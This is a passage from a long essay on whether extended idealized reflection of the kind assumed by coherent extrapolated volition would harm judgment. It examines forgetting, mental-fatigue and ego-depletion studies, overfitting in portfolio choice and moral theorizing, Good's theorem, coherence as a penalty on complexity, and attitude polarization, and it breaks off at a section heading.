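If forgetting causes the harm, full recall removes it. With all twelve features in mind, the student scores A at 16 and B at −16 however long she deliberates, and her values don't change. Forgetting is therefore the clearest candidate for a removable limit. Removing it doesn't require an idealized mind, since a person looking for a real apartment can reread the advertisement. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) also traces the human result to memory, and language models that could look back at every statement mostly did better on a similar task when they reasoned first.

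Giving people in an extrapolation more time but only ordinary memories would make matters worse, because they would have far more to forget in a thousand years than in three minutes. They could keep records, but records help only when consulted, and no one could hold them all in mind at once. This hardly matters for a weighted sum, since a person can add up the features one by one on paper, but it does matter when features affect one another. For example, street noise may be unimportant if the bedroom faces the courtyard, and someone who has to consider the two facts on different days may miss the connection. Moral arguments probably depend on each other in this way more than apartment features do, so people would need a larger working memory as well as complete records.

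Better recall might even worsen one kind of harm. If the explanation is right, Payne and colleagues' participants went wrong by attending to less important things. A thinker who can recall everything has more of those things to attend to.

How much this should reassure someone worried about CEV depends on whether deliberation did any harm in the first place. The best evidence is that people who deliberate for a few minutes choose no worse than people who spend those minutes on puzzles. If so, the apartment experiments don't support the claim that long reflection is dangerous. They also give no reason to think idealization would cure the other harms of overthinking, since there was no harm here for it to cure. And a null result with twelve features and three minutes of thought doesn't rule out harm from forgetting over centuries, when there would be far more to forget. The argument that better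 recall would prevent such harm rests mostly on the arithmetic of the weighted sum, and on one experiment in which people took notes.

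## Mental fatigue after hours of thinking

The people in the apartment experiments thought for minutes. Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022) point out in *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control* that after four or five hours of play, even professional chess players start to make mistakes they would not make when rested. An extrapolation that adds a thousand years would last far longer than that, so it matters how tiredness affects judgment and whether a simulated person would have to get tired at all.

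### A day of letters

Wiehler and colleagues had 40 people do computer tasks for six and a quarter hours. A letter appeared every 1.6 seconds. In one task, participants sorted it as a vowel or consonant, or as upper or lower case, depending on its colour. In the other, they said whether it matched an earlier letter. For the 24 people in the hard group, the sorting rule changed 12 times in every 24 letters, and they compared each letter with the one three back. For the 16 in the easy group, the rule changed once in every 24 letters, and they compared each letter with the one just before it.

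After every 24 letters, each person made four choices between a smaller reward with little or no drawback and 50 euros with a larger one. The drawback was a wait of up to a year, half an hour of extra mental work, half an hour on an exercise bike, or a chance of winning nothing. The researchers had set the smaller rewards so that each person began the day choosing them about half the time. As the day went on, the hard group chose them more often, while the easy group did not change significantly. According to a news report that Bownds (2022) quotes on his blog, the difference between the groups was about 10%.

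The researchers' model of these choices separates impatience from a general pull toward the easy option. A reward of *R* euros that arrives after *D* days has the value

*V* = *R* e^(−*kD*),

where *k* measures how steeply the person discounts delay. The probability of choosing the low-cost option is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−[*β*(*V*_low − *V*_high) + *b*])),

where *β* measures how closely choices follow the values and *b* is an extra push toward the low-cost option. Suppose *k* is 0.007. Then 50 euros in 30 days is worth about 40.50 euros today, and someone offered 40.50 now takes it half the time if *b* is zero. If *b* rises to 0.4, she takes it 60% of the time, although she values both rewards as before.

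The groups diverged over the day in *b* (*p* = 0.02) but not detectably in *k* or *β*. The difference in *b* appeared in choices about waiting, mental work and cycling, but not in the lotteries, so tired people hadn't simply become more cautious. With 40 participants, a small change in *k* could have gone unnoticed. But if *k* stayed the same, fatigue affected the tired participants' choices without affecting one part of their values, how much they cared about a month's delay.

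The person was evenly divided between the same offers in the morning, so the shift to taking 40.50 euros now is inconsistent, even though that choice is not a mistake in itself.

Fatigue did not visibly reduce performance on the letter tasks. Both groups stayed above 80% correct, and the hard group's accuracy fell no faster than the other group's. Participants earned three euros for each percentage point above 75%, which may have kept them trying. Both groups reported getting more tired at about the same rate, but their pupil responses differed. In the hard group, pupils widened less and less during the choices, a sign of less mental effort, though people took as long to decide as before.

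An earlier workday study from the same laboratory, *Neural mechanisms underlying the impact of daylong cognitive work on economic decisions* (Blain, Hollard and Pessiglione, 2016), also found that people chose more impulsively after difficult tasks. *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies* (Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih, 2015), from a different laboratory, compared 60 to 90 minutes of taxing mental work with relaxing videos and reported that the work made economic preferences less stable.

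None of these people spent the day deliberating about the choices they then made, since the letters had nothing to do with money or bicycles. The experiments therefore show how fatigue affects judgment, but they don't test the effects of thinking about one question for too long. A person who reflects on a single moral question all day would face both fatigue and the effects of dwelling on that question.

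### Short tasks and ego depletion

The theory of ego depletion is a much more famous claim about tired minds, but it is based on experiments with much shorter tasks. The theory is that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it once leaves less for the next occasion. In the usual experiment, half the participants do a task that requires self-control, the other half do an easier version, and everyone then takes another test of self-control.

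Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, write that their earlier analysis of published studies found an effect of 0.62 standard deviations. Other researchers later corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects and estimated that it was close to zero. Hagger, Chatzisarantis and many others then ran the experiment in 23 laboratories with 2,141 people. Participants did an easy or hard task of spotting the letter "e", then took a reaction-time test. Drummond and Philipp (2017), in *“Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications” and “A Multi-Lab Pre-Registered Replication”*, summarize the effect as trivial and not significantly different from zero.

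One objection is that the hard task wasn't hard enough. In the original version, people cross out every "e" until this becomes a habit, then have to resist the habit when the rules change. Dang (2016) points out in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* that the replication left out the habit-forming stage.

Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-site preregistered paradigmatic test of the ego-depletion effect*, tested for the effect again with different procedures, in 36 laboratories and 3,531 people. They found an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, which was not significant. Their data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one of around 0.30. When they included the excluded participants, the effect rose to 0.08 and became significant, and it seemed larger among people who reported more fatigue. Englert and Bertrams (2021),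 in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, think that this experiment doesn't settle whether the effect exists, but even 0.08 is only about an eighth of the original estimate.

These failures are a reason for caution about the workday result, but they don't refute it, since a few minutes of self-control are very different from six hours of remembering letters. Effects found in 40 people with *p* = 0.02 often shrink when many laboratories repeat the experiment.

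The claim that mental work makes people feel tired is much less controversial. In *Differential effects of caffeine, acute aerobic exercise, and placebo on mental fatigue*, participants' reported fatigue rose by about 0.74 standard deviations after 30 minutes of the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The editorial *Effort-based decision-making and cognitive fatigue* describes four experiments in which mental work also impaired performance. In one of them, a 32-minute memory task impaired people's arm-pointing and left them fatigued for about 20 minutes.

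### A build-up or a shortage

Wiehler and colleagues propose that hard thinking leaves behind a substance that the brain must clear, which makes further controlled thought more demanding. Their candidate is glutamate, a chemical that brain cells use to excite one another and that can poison them if too much builds up outside them. They estimated its concentration with magnetic resonance spectroscopy, a type of brain scan. At the end of the day, the hard group had more glutamate than the easy group in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in controlled thought, but not in the visual cortex.

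The news report on Bownds's blog describes this as an 8% rise in the hard group, but in the paper the gap opened mainly because glutamate fell in the easy group, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that the unfamiliar scanner had raised everyone's level in the morning. They also found that glutamate and a related chemical, measured together, diffused faster in the hard group as the day went on, as they would if more of them lay outside the cells. People whose diffusion rose more also shifted more toward options that required less effort or waiting (*r* = 0.43). The correlation with glutamate concentration was weaker and not significant.

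In *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance* (Möller, 2022), the main objection is a matter of arithmetic. The gap between the groups was about 10%, or roughly 1 millimole per litre of tissue. The space outside the cells makes up about a fifth of the tissue, so if all the extra glutamate were there, its concentration would be

1 / 0.2 = 5 millimoles per litre.

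That is about a hundred times the level that kills brain cells within minutes, so the scan must have measured mostly something else. Möller suggests that the easy tasks became routine, so the easy group's brains needed less energy and their glutamate fell. He doesn't rule out a much smaller build-up, but these scans could not detect one.

A shortage would also fit the behaviour, and Möller considers it plausible. In *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources*, Christie and Schrater (2015) propose that the brain avoids demanding thought to save glycogen, a form of stored sugar, before it runs low. Neither explanation is generally accepted, and Otto (2026) writes that neuroscience still has no consensus on where the costs of mental effort come from.

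### A signal to do something else

Kurzban and colleagues (2013) explain mental fatigue without assuming that anything builds up or runs short. A person can do only so much at once, so working on one task means giving up the benefits of another. These lost benefits are the task's *opportunity cost*, and Kurzban and colleagues propose that the feeling of effort measures them. On their account, if a task's reward stays fixed while the task becomes less appealing than the alternatives, the person feels more and more tired and eventually puts in less effort.

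*Feeling the force* explains that even daydreaming counts as an alternative in the model, since it is immediately pleasant and always available. A hard memory task leaves less room for daydreaming than an easy one, so its opportunity cost is higher. This could explain why Wiehler's hard group changed more, without appealing to glutamate.

Better pay can restore a tired person's performance, which suggests that the person still had the ability. Robison (2025), in *Mental fatigue has psychological triggers*, likewise reports that challenging goals can prevent fatigue. But *Neural fatigue by passive induction* found that repeated exposure to a task's stimuli tired the brain networks the task relied on, even when the exposure was passive. Wiehler and colleagues add that fatigue in depression and burnout prevents people from enjoying their other opportunities, which is odd if fatigue is a signal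 that should direct people toward them.

The two accounts are compatible. In Wiehler's model, a chemical change makes controlled thought harder, and the brain then weighs that difficulty against the expected reward. Payment can make up for a metabolic burden just as it can for giving up the chance to daydream.

### Taking fatigue away

If fatigue comes from chemistry, it can be removed. A simulated thinker need not produce glutamate or use up glycogen, and an AI that only predicts the result of someone's reflection can leave the fatigue out. Fatigue would carry over only if the simulation were detailed enough to copy the brain's chemistry, and its designers could then let the person sleep or restart them from a rested state. Making the person feel fresh would not be enough, since feelings of tiredness did not track the shift in choices.

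On the opportunity-cost account, by contrast, unlimited energy would not be enough to remove fatigue, because fatigue comes partly from having to choose what to think about. Even a simulated person alone in an empty room could daydream instead of reconsidering his views on justice. Removing his fatigue would mean changing how much he wants to do other things.

One experiment suggests that mental fatigue may be hard to separate from the willingness to exert mental effort. Soutschek and Tobler (2020), in *Causal role of lateral prefrontal cortex in mental effort and fatigue*, used magnetic stimulation to disrupt part of the prefrontal cortex. According to their model, this reduced people's fatigue after accumulated effort, but it also made them less willing to exert mental effort for a reward in the first place.

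A stopping signal may also be useful. Suppose the quality of a judgment after *t* hours is

*Q*(*t*) = 60 + 8*t* − *t*²,

and that something other than fatigue causes the eventual decline, such as motivated drift. Quality peaks at 76 after four hours. A person whom fatigue stops after two hours reaches only 72, so removing the fatigue could help him. But if fatigue would have stopped him after five hours, at 75, and without it he continues for ten, he ends at 40. More stamina has given the other harm five extra hours to work.

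There is some reason to think that people stop thinking at sensible times. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, people's failed attempts at the puzzles were short, which fits a tendency to give up when they are getting nowhere. They may have stopped for reasons other than fatigue, however.

An idealized thinker might not need fatigue as a signal to stop. Wiehler and colleagues object to the opportunity-cost account of fatigue because a brain with good reason to stop could work this out without feeling tired. If so, an extrapolation could replace fatigue with a rule to stop when further thought no longer improves the answer. Such a rule is workable for a puzzle, where the thinker can see whether the pieces fit, but much harder to apply to values, where there is no answer key.

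### Rumination

Mental fatigue is different from rumination, in which a person repeatedly goes over the same distressing thoughts. Fatigue grows with demanding work and fades with rest, but people can ruminate without such work, and many do so while lying awake. A well-rested thinker can still ruminate, and a thinker who never needs rest could do so without a break.

Edward Watkins's review *Constructive and Unconstructive Repetitive Thought* (2008) links repetitive thought to depression and anxiety, but also to recovery from upsetting events and to useful planning. He proposes that the outcome depends on whether the thoughts are negative, on the person's state of mind and circumstances, and on whether the thinking is abstract or concrete. For example, a man who has let a friend down might ask why he always fails people, or what to say when he phones her tomorrow. The first, abstract question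 is more likely to keep him going over the same thoughts without resolving anything.

Reflection on one's values is largely abstract, and anyone with regrets will find some of it painful. After a century of going over his failure, the man might conclude that nobody should make promises. Extra stamina would not prevent this, and a perfect memory could make it worse by keeping the failure vivid. Being rested might help a little, if fatigue makes it harder to stop thinking about the failure. A better remedy is CEV's condition that people be more as they wish they were, since few people wish to ruminate. But the man keeps thinking about his friend partly because he cares about her, so the idealization would have to stop the repetition without making him care less.

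## Overfitting: when extra analysis fits noise

A computer program that picks investments doesn't get tired, forget its data or have to explain itself in words. If its thorough analysis still does worse than a crude rule, then removing those limits from a person would not make longer thought safe. The usual explanation for such results is overfitting, which means fitting a model or judgment to chance patterns in limited evidence, so that it does worse on new cases.

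### Dividing money equally

In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz worked out how an investor should divide her money among risky assets if she cares only about the average return and how much it varies. The best shares are

*w* = Σ⁻¹*μ* / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹*μ*),

where *μ* lists the expected returns above a safe rate of interest, Σ contains the variance of each return and the covariance of each pair, and the denominator makes the shares add up to one. Nobody knows *μ* or Σ, so investors estimate them from past returns. With 25 assets, they have to estimate 25 expected returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances.

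An investor can avoid all of this by putting the same amount into each of the *N* assets, which economists call the 1/*N* rule. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared this rule with 14 optimizing models on seven datasets. Many of the models were versions of Markowitz's method meant to reduce the damage from bad estimates. None of the 14 was consistently better than the equal split on return relative to risk, the guaranteed return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio, or the amount of trading.

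An earlier draft of the study, *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), shows how large the problem is for Markowitz's original method. Each month the researchers estimated *μ* and Σ from the previous ten years, chose the shares and recorded the next month's return. They also calculated how well the method would have done if the investor had known *μ* and Σ for the whole period in advance. The table gives Sharpe ratios, which divide the average return above the safe rate by its standard deviation, so higher is better.

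| Dataset | Markowitz, with hindsight | Markowitz, without hindsight | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock sectors | 0.3848 | 0.0794 | 0.1876 |
| International stock indexes | 0.2090 | −0.0719 | 0.1277 |
| US portfolios by size and value, with four factors | 0.5364 | −0.0031 | 0.1753 |

An example from the draft explains the collapse. Two assets both have an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. An investor should hold half her money in each. For two equally volatile assets with correlation *ρ*, Markowitz's formula reduces to

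*w*₁ = (*μ*₁ − *ρμ*₂) / [(1 − *ρ*)(*μ*₁ + *μ*₂)].

If she wrongly estimates the first return at 9%, the formula gives (0.09 − 0.0792) / 0.0017, or about 6.35. By the formula, she should put 635% of her money into the first asset and pay for it by selling 535% short in the second. Her arithmetic is correct, so rechecking it for a year would not change the answer. Her mistake is to treat a difference of one percentage point as real when it comes from the particular years she looked at.

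More data would help, but she would need far more than the five or ten years' worth that investors use in practice. Using figures typical of the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues calculate that Markowitz's method and its extensions need about 3,000 months of data (250 years) to beat the equal split with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

DeMiguel and colleagues used the equal split only as a benchmark and don't recommend it. They expect optimizing to do better when the record is long, the assets are few and the best portfolio is much better than an equal one. Popular accounts sometimes treat this research as showing that simple rules are better in general. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, quotes one such account by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and warns that the academic research behind it is messier.

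*The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. Again no strategy beat the equal split on every dataset and measure, but more strategies than before beat it on some of them. In the dataset with the most assets, 24, Markowitz's unadjusted method had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42, against 0.19 for the equal split, though it did worse on the guaranteed return an investor would accept in its place. The two studies support the modest claim that extra analysis of limited data often fails to improve on no analysis.

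### Why a simple rule can predict better

In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) similarly argue that in human judgment, more information or computation can lower accuracy beyond a certain point, even when they take no effort. Psychologists often assume instead that people use rules of thumb to save effort and lose some accuracy as a result. On that assumption, a person with unlimited time should give the rules up.

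One example is a rule called take-the-best. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person starts with the most reliable clue, such as whether a city has a soccer team in the major league. If only one city has a team, she picks that city and stops. Otherwise she goes on to the next clue. Researchers compared this rule with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that estimates a weight for every clue, in 20 studies on subjects such as school dropout rates. Take-the-best used 2.4 clues on average and regression used 7.7. Regression fitted the known cases better, but take-the-best predicted new cases better. Tallying, which uses all the clues but weights them equally, also predicted new cases better than regression.

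To explain such results, Gigerenzer and Brighton use a standard formula from statistics:

total error = (bias)² + variance + noise.

When many people apply the same method, each to a different sample of evidence from the same source, bias is the gap between their average answer and the truth, and variance is how widely their answers scatter around that average. Noise is the part of each new observation that no method could predict. A simple method usually has more bias because it can't represent everything that matters, while a flexible method usually has more variance because it also adapts to the peculiarities of its sample.

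Gigerenzer and Brighton demonstrate this with the daily temperature in London in 2000. They fitted curves to random samples of 30 observations. More flexible curves fitted the samples better, but a moderately flexible curve (a polynomial of degree 4) best predicted other observations, and predictions got worse with more flexible curves. They also invented a climate whose true pattern was a polynomial of degree 3. Curves of degree 2 predicted it better than curves of degree 10, even though only the curves of degree 10 can match the true pattern.

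Simple rules do not always predict better than complex ones. In an artificial environment where the clues were unrelated, take-the-best predicted worse than a version that accounted for how the clues depend on each other. The better method can also change as the sample grows.

### Twenty moral judgments

The same formula can be applied to someone working out what she values. Suppose a woman has judged how wrong it was to break a promise in each of 20 cases. Her mood and the wording of each case add noise with a variance of 1 to her judgments. She wants a general account of when breaking a promise is wrong, so she picks *k* considerations, such as whether anyone relied on the promise, and weights them to match her judgments as closely as possible by least squares, the usual method. The resulting account has an average variance of *k*/20.

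With two considerations she leaves out some things that matter, which gives a squared bias of, say, 0.2. With ten she leaves out nothing.

| Considerations | Squared bias | Variance | Error beyond noise | Average squared misfit to the 20 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The account with two considerations is the most accurate of the three, but it matches her judgments worst. The account with 20 considerations reproduces every judgment, including the effects of her moods. If she looks only at how well each account fits, every addition will seem like an improvement.

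More thinking tends to raise *k*, because she keeps noticing things that might matter, such as who made the promise, how long ago, and whether a witness was present. But it leaves the 20 judgments unchanged. In *Algorithms to Live By* (2016), Brian Christian and Tom Griffiths claim that overthinking is overfitting in this sense.

Values have no answer key, but we can still speak of error in the example if "truth" means the judgment she would give on average over many moods and wordings. By that standard, she can be wrong about her own values even if there are no moral facts. However, the standard would not count a prejudice she has in every mood as an error, because it is not noise.

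Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, separate the sources of error in a way that shows what extra thinking can and can't fix. They are writing about machine learning, where a system's error has three parts:

- *Optimization error* arises when the system doesn't find the best fit to its data, for example because it runs out of computing time.
- *Approximation error* arises when the system can't represent the right answer at all.
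- *Estimation error* arises because a finite set of data differs from the world it came from.

More subjective time could reduce a thinker's optimization error, and a better brain could also reduce the approximation error, but neither would add data to the 20 judgments. Developers of machine learning systems often stop training early, accepting some optimization error, because fitting the data more closely can make predictions worse. An extrapolation that ran for a thousand years would instead keep fitting the same 20 judgments more closely.

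Overfitting explains some of the experiments on human overthinking better than others. It could explain the poster study, because the women may have thought of reasons that just happened to come to mind that afternoon and were a poor guide to what they would like later. It doesn't explain the course study well, in which students rated every detail of their courses. If rating pushed them toward weighting the details equally, they came close to tallying, a low-variance method that should often have helped them.

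Gigerenzer and Brighton also mention that expert golfers, unlike novices, putt better with three seconds than with unlimited time. They add that such findings have different explanations, and too much attention can disrupt a skilled movement without any overfitting.

### Good's theorem

A theorem in decision theory seems to rule out harm from extra information. L. J. Savage (1954) and I. J. Good (1967) each proved a version of it. As Graves (1989) summarizes the result in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, free information never has negative expected utility for someone who updates by conditionalization on what she learns for certain. That is, after learning *e*, she replaces her probability for each claim with the probability she previously gave it on the assumption that *e* is true.

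The proof is short. Let *a* stand for an option, *U*(*a*) for its utility and E for an expected value. Without information, she picks the option with the highest E[*U*(*a*)]. With information, she waits for the result *e* and picks the option that is best given *e*. That option is at least as good, given *e*, as the one she would have chosen without looking. Since this is true for every result, it is also true on average:

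Σ *P*(*e*) max E[*U*(*a*) | *e*] ≥ max E[*U*(*a*)].

The sum covers all possible results, and each maximum covers all her options, so if the information is useless, she can still choose as she would have without it.

Suppose she can have a sure 0.6 or take a bet that pays 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. Without information she takes the 0.6. Now someone offers her a free test that says whether the bet will win and is right 80% of the time. Half the time it predicts a win, and then the bet is worth 0.8, so she takes it. The other half of the time the bet is worth only 0.2, so she keeps the 0.6. Her expected value is

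0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

But suppose the test is worthless and its answers are random, while she still believes that it is 80% accurate. She takes the bet on the same occasions, and now it wins only half the time. Her expected value falls to

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55,

which is less than the 0.6 she could have had without the test. The test doesn't even have to be worthless to do harm. As long as she trusts it at 80%, she loses by using it whenever its real accuracy is below 60%.

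Her own probabilities still imply an expected value of 0.7. The theorem holds for the probabilities a person has, so it offers no protection if those probabilities are badly wrong. For information to help in fact, four conditions have to hold:

- *She updates correctly.* Someone who wants the bet to win may give too much weight to a favourable result.
- *Her prior is sound.* The prior is the set of probabilities she starts with, including how far she trusts the test.
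- *Her utilities stay fixed.* If looking into the bet changes how much she cares about money, the values before and after are not comparable.
- *The information costs nothing.* This is roughly true for an idealized thinker.

Certainty about the evidence is less important. Graves extends the theorem to people who are uncertain of their evidence, such as someone reading a test result in dim light, provided they revise their probabilities by a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.

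### A penalty on complexity

Good's theorem is compatible with overfitting because least squares violates the second condition. It uses no prior expectation about how much each consideration matters, so it leaves the estimated weights unadjusted. A woman with a sound prior about promises would still use all ten considerations, but she would move the uncertain weights toward zero. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and it is one way to penalize complexity.

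In the example, the eight extra considerations account for the squared bias of 0.2 when she ignores them, and for 0.4 of the variance when she fits them in full. If she keeps a fraction *s* of their estimated effect, her error beyond noise is

0.1 + 0.2(1 − *s*)² + 0.4*s*².

This is lowest when *s* is one third, at about 0.23, compared with 0.3 if she ignores the eight considerations and 0.5 if she fits them in full. So Good is right that she need not lose by considering more, provided she gives it the right weight. But if she keeps two thirds of the effect, her error is back at 0.3, and if she keeps more, she does worse than if she had never thought of the extra considerations. The right fraction depends on how much those considerations matter, and she can estimate that only roughly from 20 noisy judgments.

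The portfolio study suggests that people can know about overfitting, try to correct for it and still fail. One of the 14 models, Bayes-Stein, shrinks the estimated returns toward a common value. In the draft, DeMiguel and colleagues found that it did only slightly better than Markowitz's unadjusted method, because it still relied too much on the estimated returns. Bans on short selling helped more when combined with shrinkage. One of the best models banned short selling and used only the variances and covariances, without any estimates of expected return.

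### Thinking without outside evidence

It's unclear whether Good's theorem applies to thinking, because thinking for another week doesn't bring in a fact from outside, as the test of the bet did. In standard Bayesian theory, a rational person is already certain of every logical truth and knows everything that follows from her beliefs. She has nothing to learn by thinking, so we can't use the theorem to determine whether more thinking would help someone who does have something to learn.

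The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a way around this in 1967, and Pettigrew (2020) develops it in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*. A world is *personally possible* for someone if she hasn't yet ruled it out by observation or reasoning. Such a world can be logically impossible. For example, someone who has never seen the proof that there are infinitely many primes may not have ruled out a world with finitely many. When she works through the proof, she rules that world out, just as she would rule out a world with no goat in front of her if she saw one there. Reasoning and observation then both shrink the set of worlds still open.

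On this account thinking can count as free information, and Pettigrew uses Good's theorem to explain when people deserve criticism for their logical ignorance. He requires knowledge of all logical truths only from ideal agents with unlimited computation and storage. This helps the case for a long extrapolation, because if reasoning is free and never misleads, an idealized thinker should do as much of it as she can.

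Pettigrew says little about when a piece of reasoning has really ruled out a world. He mentions, but doesn't rely on, a possible requirement that the process be reliable, meaning that it tends not to exclude the actual world. Filling in a truth table meets this requirement. It is much less clear that considering moral arguments does, because a persuasive but invalid argument can lead someone to dismiss the right answer, just as a worthless test can mislead a person who trusts it.

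Small error rates add up over a long time. Suppose each new argument has a 1% chance of leading her to permanently exclude the right answer, independently of the others. After 100 arguments, the probability that the right answer is still open is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 500, it is less than 1%. She can do better if she rechecks old arguments, but then the outcome depends on how well she checks, not just on how long she thinks.

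The account needs a prior as well as flawless logic. With logic, the woman with the 20 judgments could work out what each theory of promising implies about each case, but she would need a prior to decide how much to trust a theory with ten considerations compared with one that has two.

### Coherence as a guard

People thinking about their values more often try to make their judgments agree with one another, and rarely fit weights to cases as statisticians do. John Rawls called the end point of this process reflective equilibrium. A person revises her principles to suit her judgments about cases, and her judgments to suit her principles, until they no longer conflict. If the result is a simpler set of views, long reflection might protect her against overfitting.

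*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for something similar. It aims to explain why language models can sometimes become more accurate without being given the right answers. The paper calls a set of answers coherent if they are jointly probable, so that each is easy to predict from the others. Such a set is also easy to compress, much as a photograph of a clear sky makes a smaller file than one of a crowd.

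They then consider a learner with *N* correctly labelled examples and a large number of questions without answers. A learner who only tries to match the labels will overfit. The remedy is to maximize accuracy on the labelled examples minus a penalty,

√[(2*L* + *c*) / 2*N*],

where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the whole set of answers and *c* is a constant that depends on how much confidence the learner wants in the result. When *L* is large compared with *c*, a description four times as long has about twice the penalty. The penalty shrinks as *N* grows, because a learner with more evidence can afford a more complicated view. Qiu and colleagues prove that seeking coherence is equivalent to keeping *L* small.

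This is a good reason to doubt that reflection must overfit. A person who spends years looking for a few principles that cover all her judgments may be lowering *k*. She may also notice that one of her 20 judgments fits nothing else she believes, and conclude that she made it in a bad mood.

How well this works depends on the prior, which determines how many bits are needed to encode each set of answers. Qiu and colleagues show that the best prior is the one closest to the source of the correct answers. For a language model, they use what it learned from its original training data, and they say the information that seems to come from nowhere was already there. For a person, the prior is her sense of which moral views are natural and which are strained. If her upbringing made it seem natural that some people count for less, the most coherent version of her views may keep that belief and discard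 the few sympathetic judgments that contradict it.

Coherence in this sense also requires more than consistency. A person can remove every contradiction from her views by adding exceptions. She might decide that promises bind unless they are made to a cousin, and then that promises to a cousin do bind if the cousin has moved abroad. With enough exceptions, all 20 judgments are consistent, but she has overfitted completely. Only a penalty for each exception prevents this. Too large a penalty also does harm, because it may leave her with a single principle that ignores half of what she cares about, which would be a return to bias.

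### What to add besides time

Good's theorem and the mathematics of coherence both show that more thinking doesn't have to do harm. But both require either new evidence or a correct penalty on complexity, and more time doesn't supply either one.

In the promise example, new evidence means more judgments. With *n* judgments, the account with two considerations has an error of 0.2 + 2/*n*, and the account with ten has an error of 10/*n*. The errors are equal at 40 judgments, and beyond that the account with ten has the smaller error. A thinker with centuries to think could easily imagine thousands of cases and judge each one. Some of her thinking would then produce evidence, so her data need not stay fixed.

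But imagining more cases averages out only the noise in her judgments that differs from one case to the next. If 0.3 of the variance comes from something that affects all of them equally, such as a gloomy temperament, averaging 20 judgments of similar cases leaves a variance of 0.3 + 0.7/20, or 0.335, and averaging a million still leaves about 0.3. Her later judgments will also reflect the theory she has formed by then, so they can't test it fairly. Judgments by people with different temperaments, or by the same person after experiences she could not have imagined, would help more. Some of these could come from CEV's conditions that people know more and grow up farther together, but not from its condition that they think faster.

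She could also use her time to find the right penalty. Statisticians do this by cross-validation, which means fitting each theory to part of the data and checking how well it predicts the rest. The woman could set aside five of her 20 judgments, build theories on the other 15 and keep the theory that best predicts the five she set aside. This takes only thought, and it would often show her that the theory with ten considerations is too complicated.

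The check becomes less useful the more theories she tries. Suppose each of the five judgments is either "wrong" or "not wrong". A random theory has a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five. If she tries two theories, a perfect match is some evidence for the theory. If she tries 1,000 random ones, about 31 will match by luck, and she can't tell them from a good theory. A long extrapolation gives her time to try far more than 1,000. She would have to make the check stricter the longer she searched, or keep collecting judgments she hadn't used to form any of the theories.

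## Thinking toward the conclusion one wants

The woman working out when it is wrong to break a promise made errors because of noise, which pushed her judgments in no particular direction. If she had just broken a promise herself, she would also have a reason to prefer some conclusions to others. Motivated drift is the gradual movement of a thinker's conclusions toward what they want to be true or permitted. No experiment shows the whole process. Studies of thinking time show that opinions move as people think, but most of their participants had no stake in the answer. Studies of political opinion show that a stake affects how people reason, but they don't vary how long people reason.

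### Opinions that grow more extreme

In the 1970s the psychologist Abraham Tesser and his colleagues studied how people's opinions change when they think about something without learning anything new. Tesser and Conlee (1975) varied how long people thought about social and political issues and news photographs. Gladding (2008) reports in *Structure on Attitude Polarization* that opinions grew steadily more extreme between 30 and 90 seconds of thought, and that the increase from 90 to 180 seconds was larger. People moved further toward the side they had started on.

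*Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change* (Tesser and Cowan, 1975) reports a related experiment in which 64 students rated imaginary people, each described by four or eight adjectives, on a scale from −7 to 7. Each student then reread four of the descriptions, two of people they had moderately liked and two of people they had moderately disliked. After returning each description, the student either thought about the person for 90 seconds or spent the time answering general-knowledge questions, and then rated the person again. After thinking, 52% of the opinions had become more extreme, compared with 39% after the questions. The shifts were small. With four adjectives, ratings became more extreme by an average of 0.53 of a point after thinking and less extreme by 0.34 after the questions. With eight adjectives, the two groups didn't differ.

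Tesser's explanation is that how much people like someone depends on what they believe about him, and that thinking adds beliefs that fit their initial liking. Someone who has read that a man is honest and patient may infer that he is also kind, and so like him more. Gladding describes people also making their beliefs fit by reinterpreting ambiguous information and discounting contrary information. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) suspect that even repeated exposure to a thing can make opinions of it more extreme, if people silently repeat their judgment each time.

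The explanation accounts for the difference between four adjectives and eight, since a short description leaves more room for invention. A more direct check did not support it. Students wrote down their thoughts after giving their ratings, and those who had concentrated on the person listed no more fitting thoughts than those who had not. Tesser and Cowan blame the measure, because students could write for as long as they liked and may have come up with new thoughts while writing. Sadler and Tesser (1973) had already found the expected difference. But *Cognitive complexity and the affects of thought on attitude change* reports a result contrary to Tesser's explanation and suggests that the effect is less general and less powerful than it seemed.

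It isn't obvious that these people overthought. An imaginary person has no true likeability, so an extreme rating is no more mistaken than a mild one. But the direction of the change is suspicious, because an observer could predict it from the first rating alone. If thinking had uncovered something about the man on the card, what it uncovered should sometimes have counted against the first impression.

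### What holds opinions back

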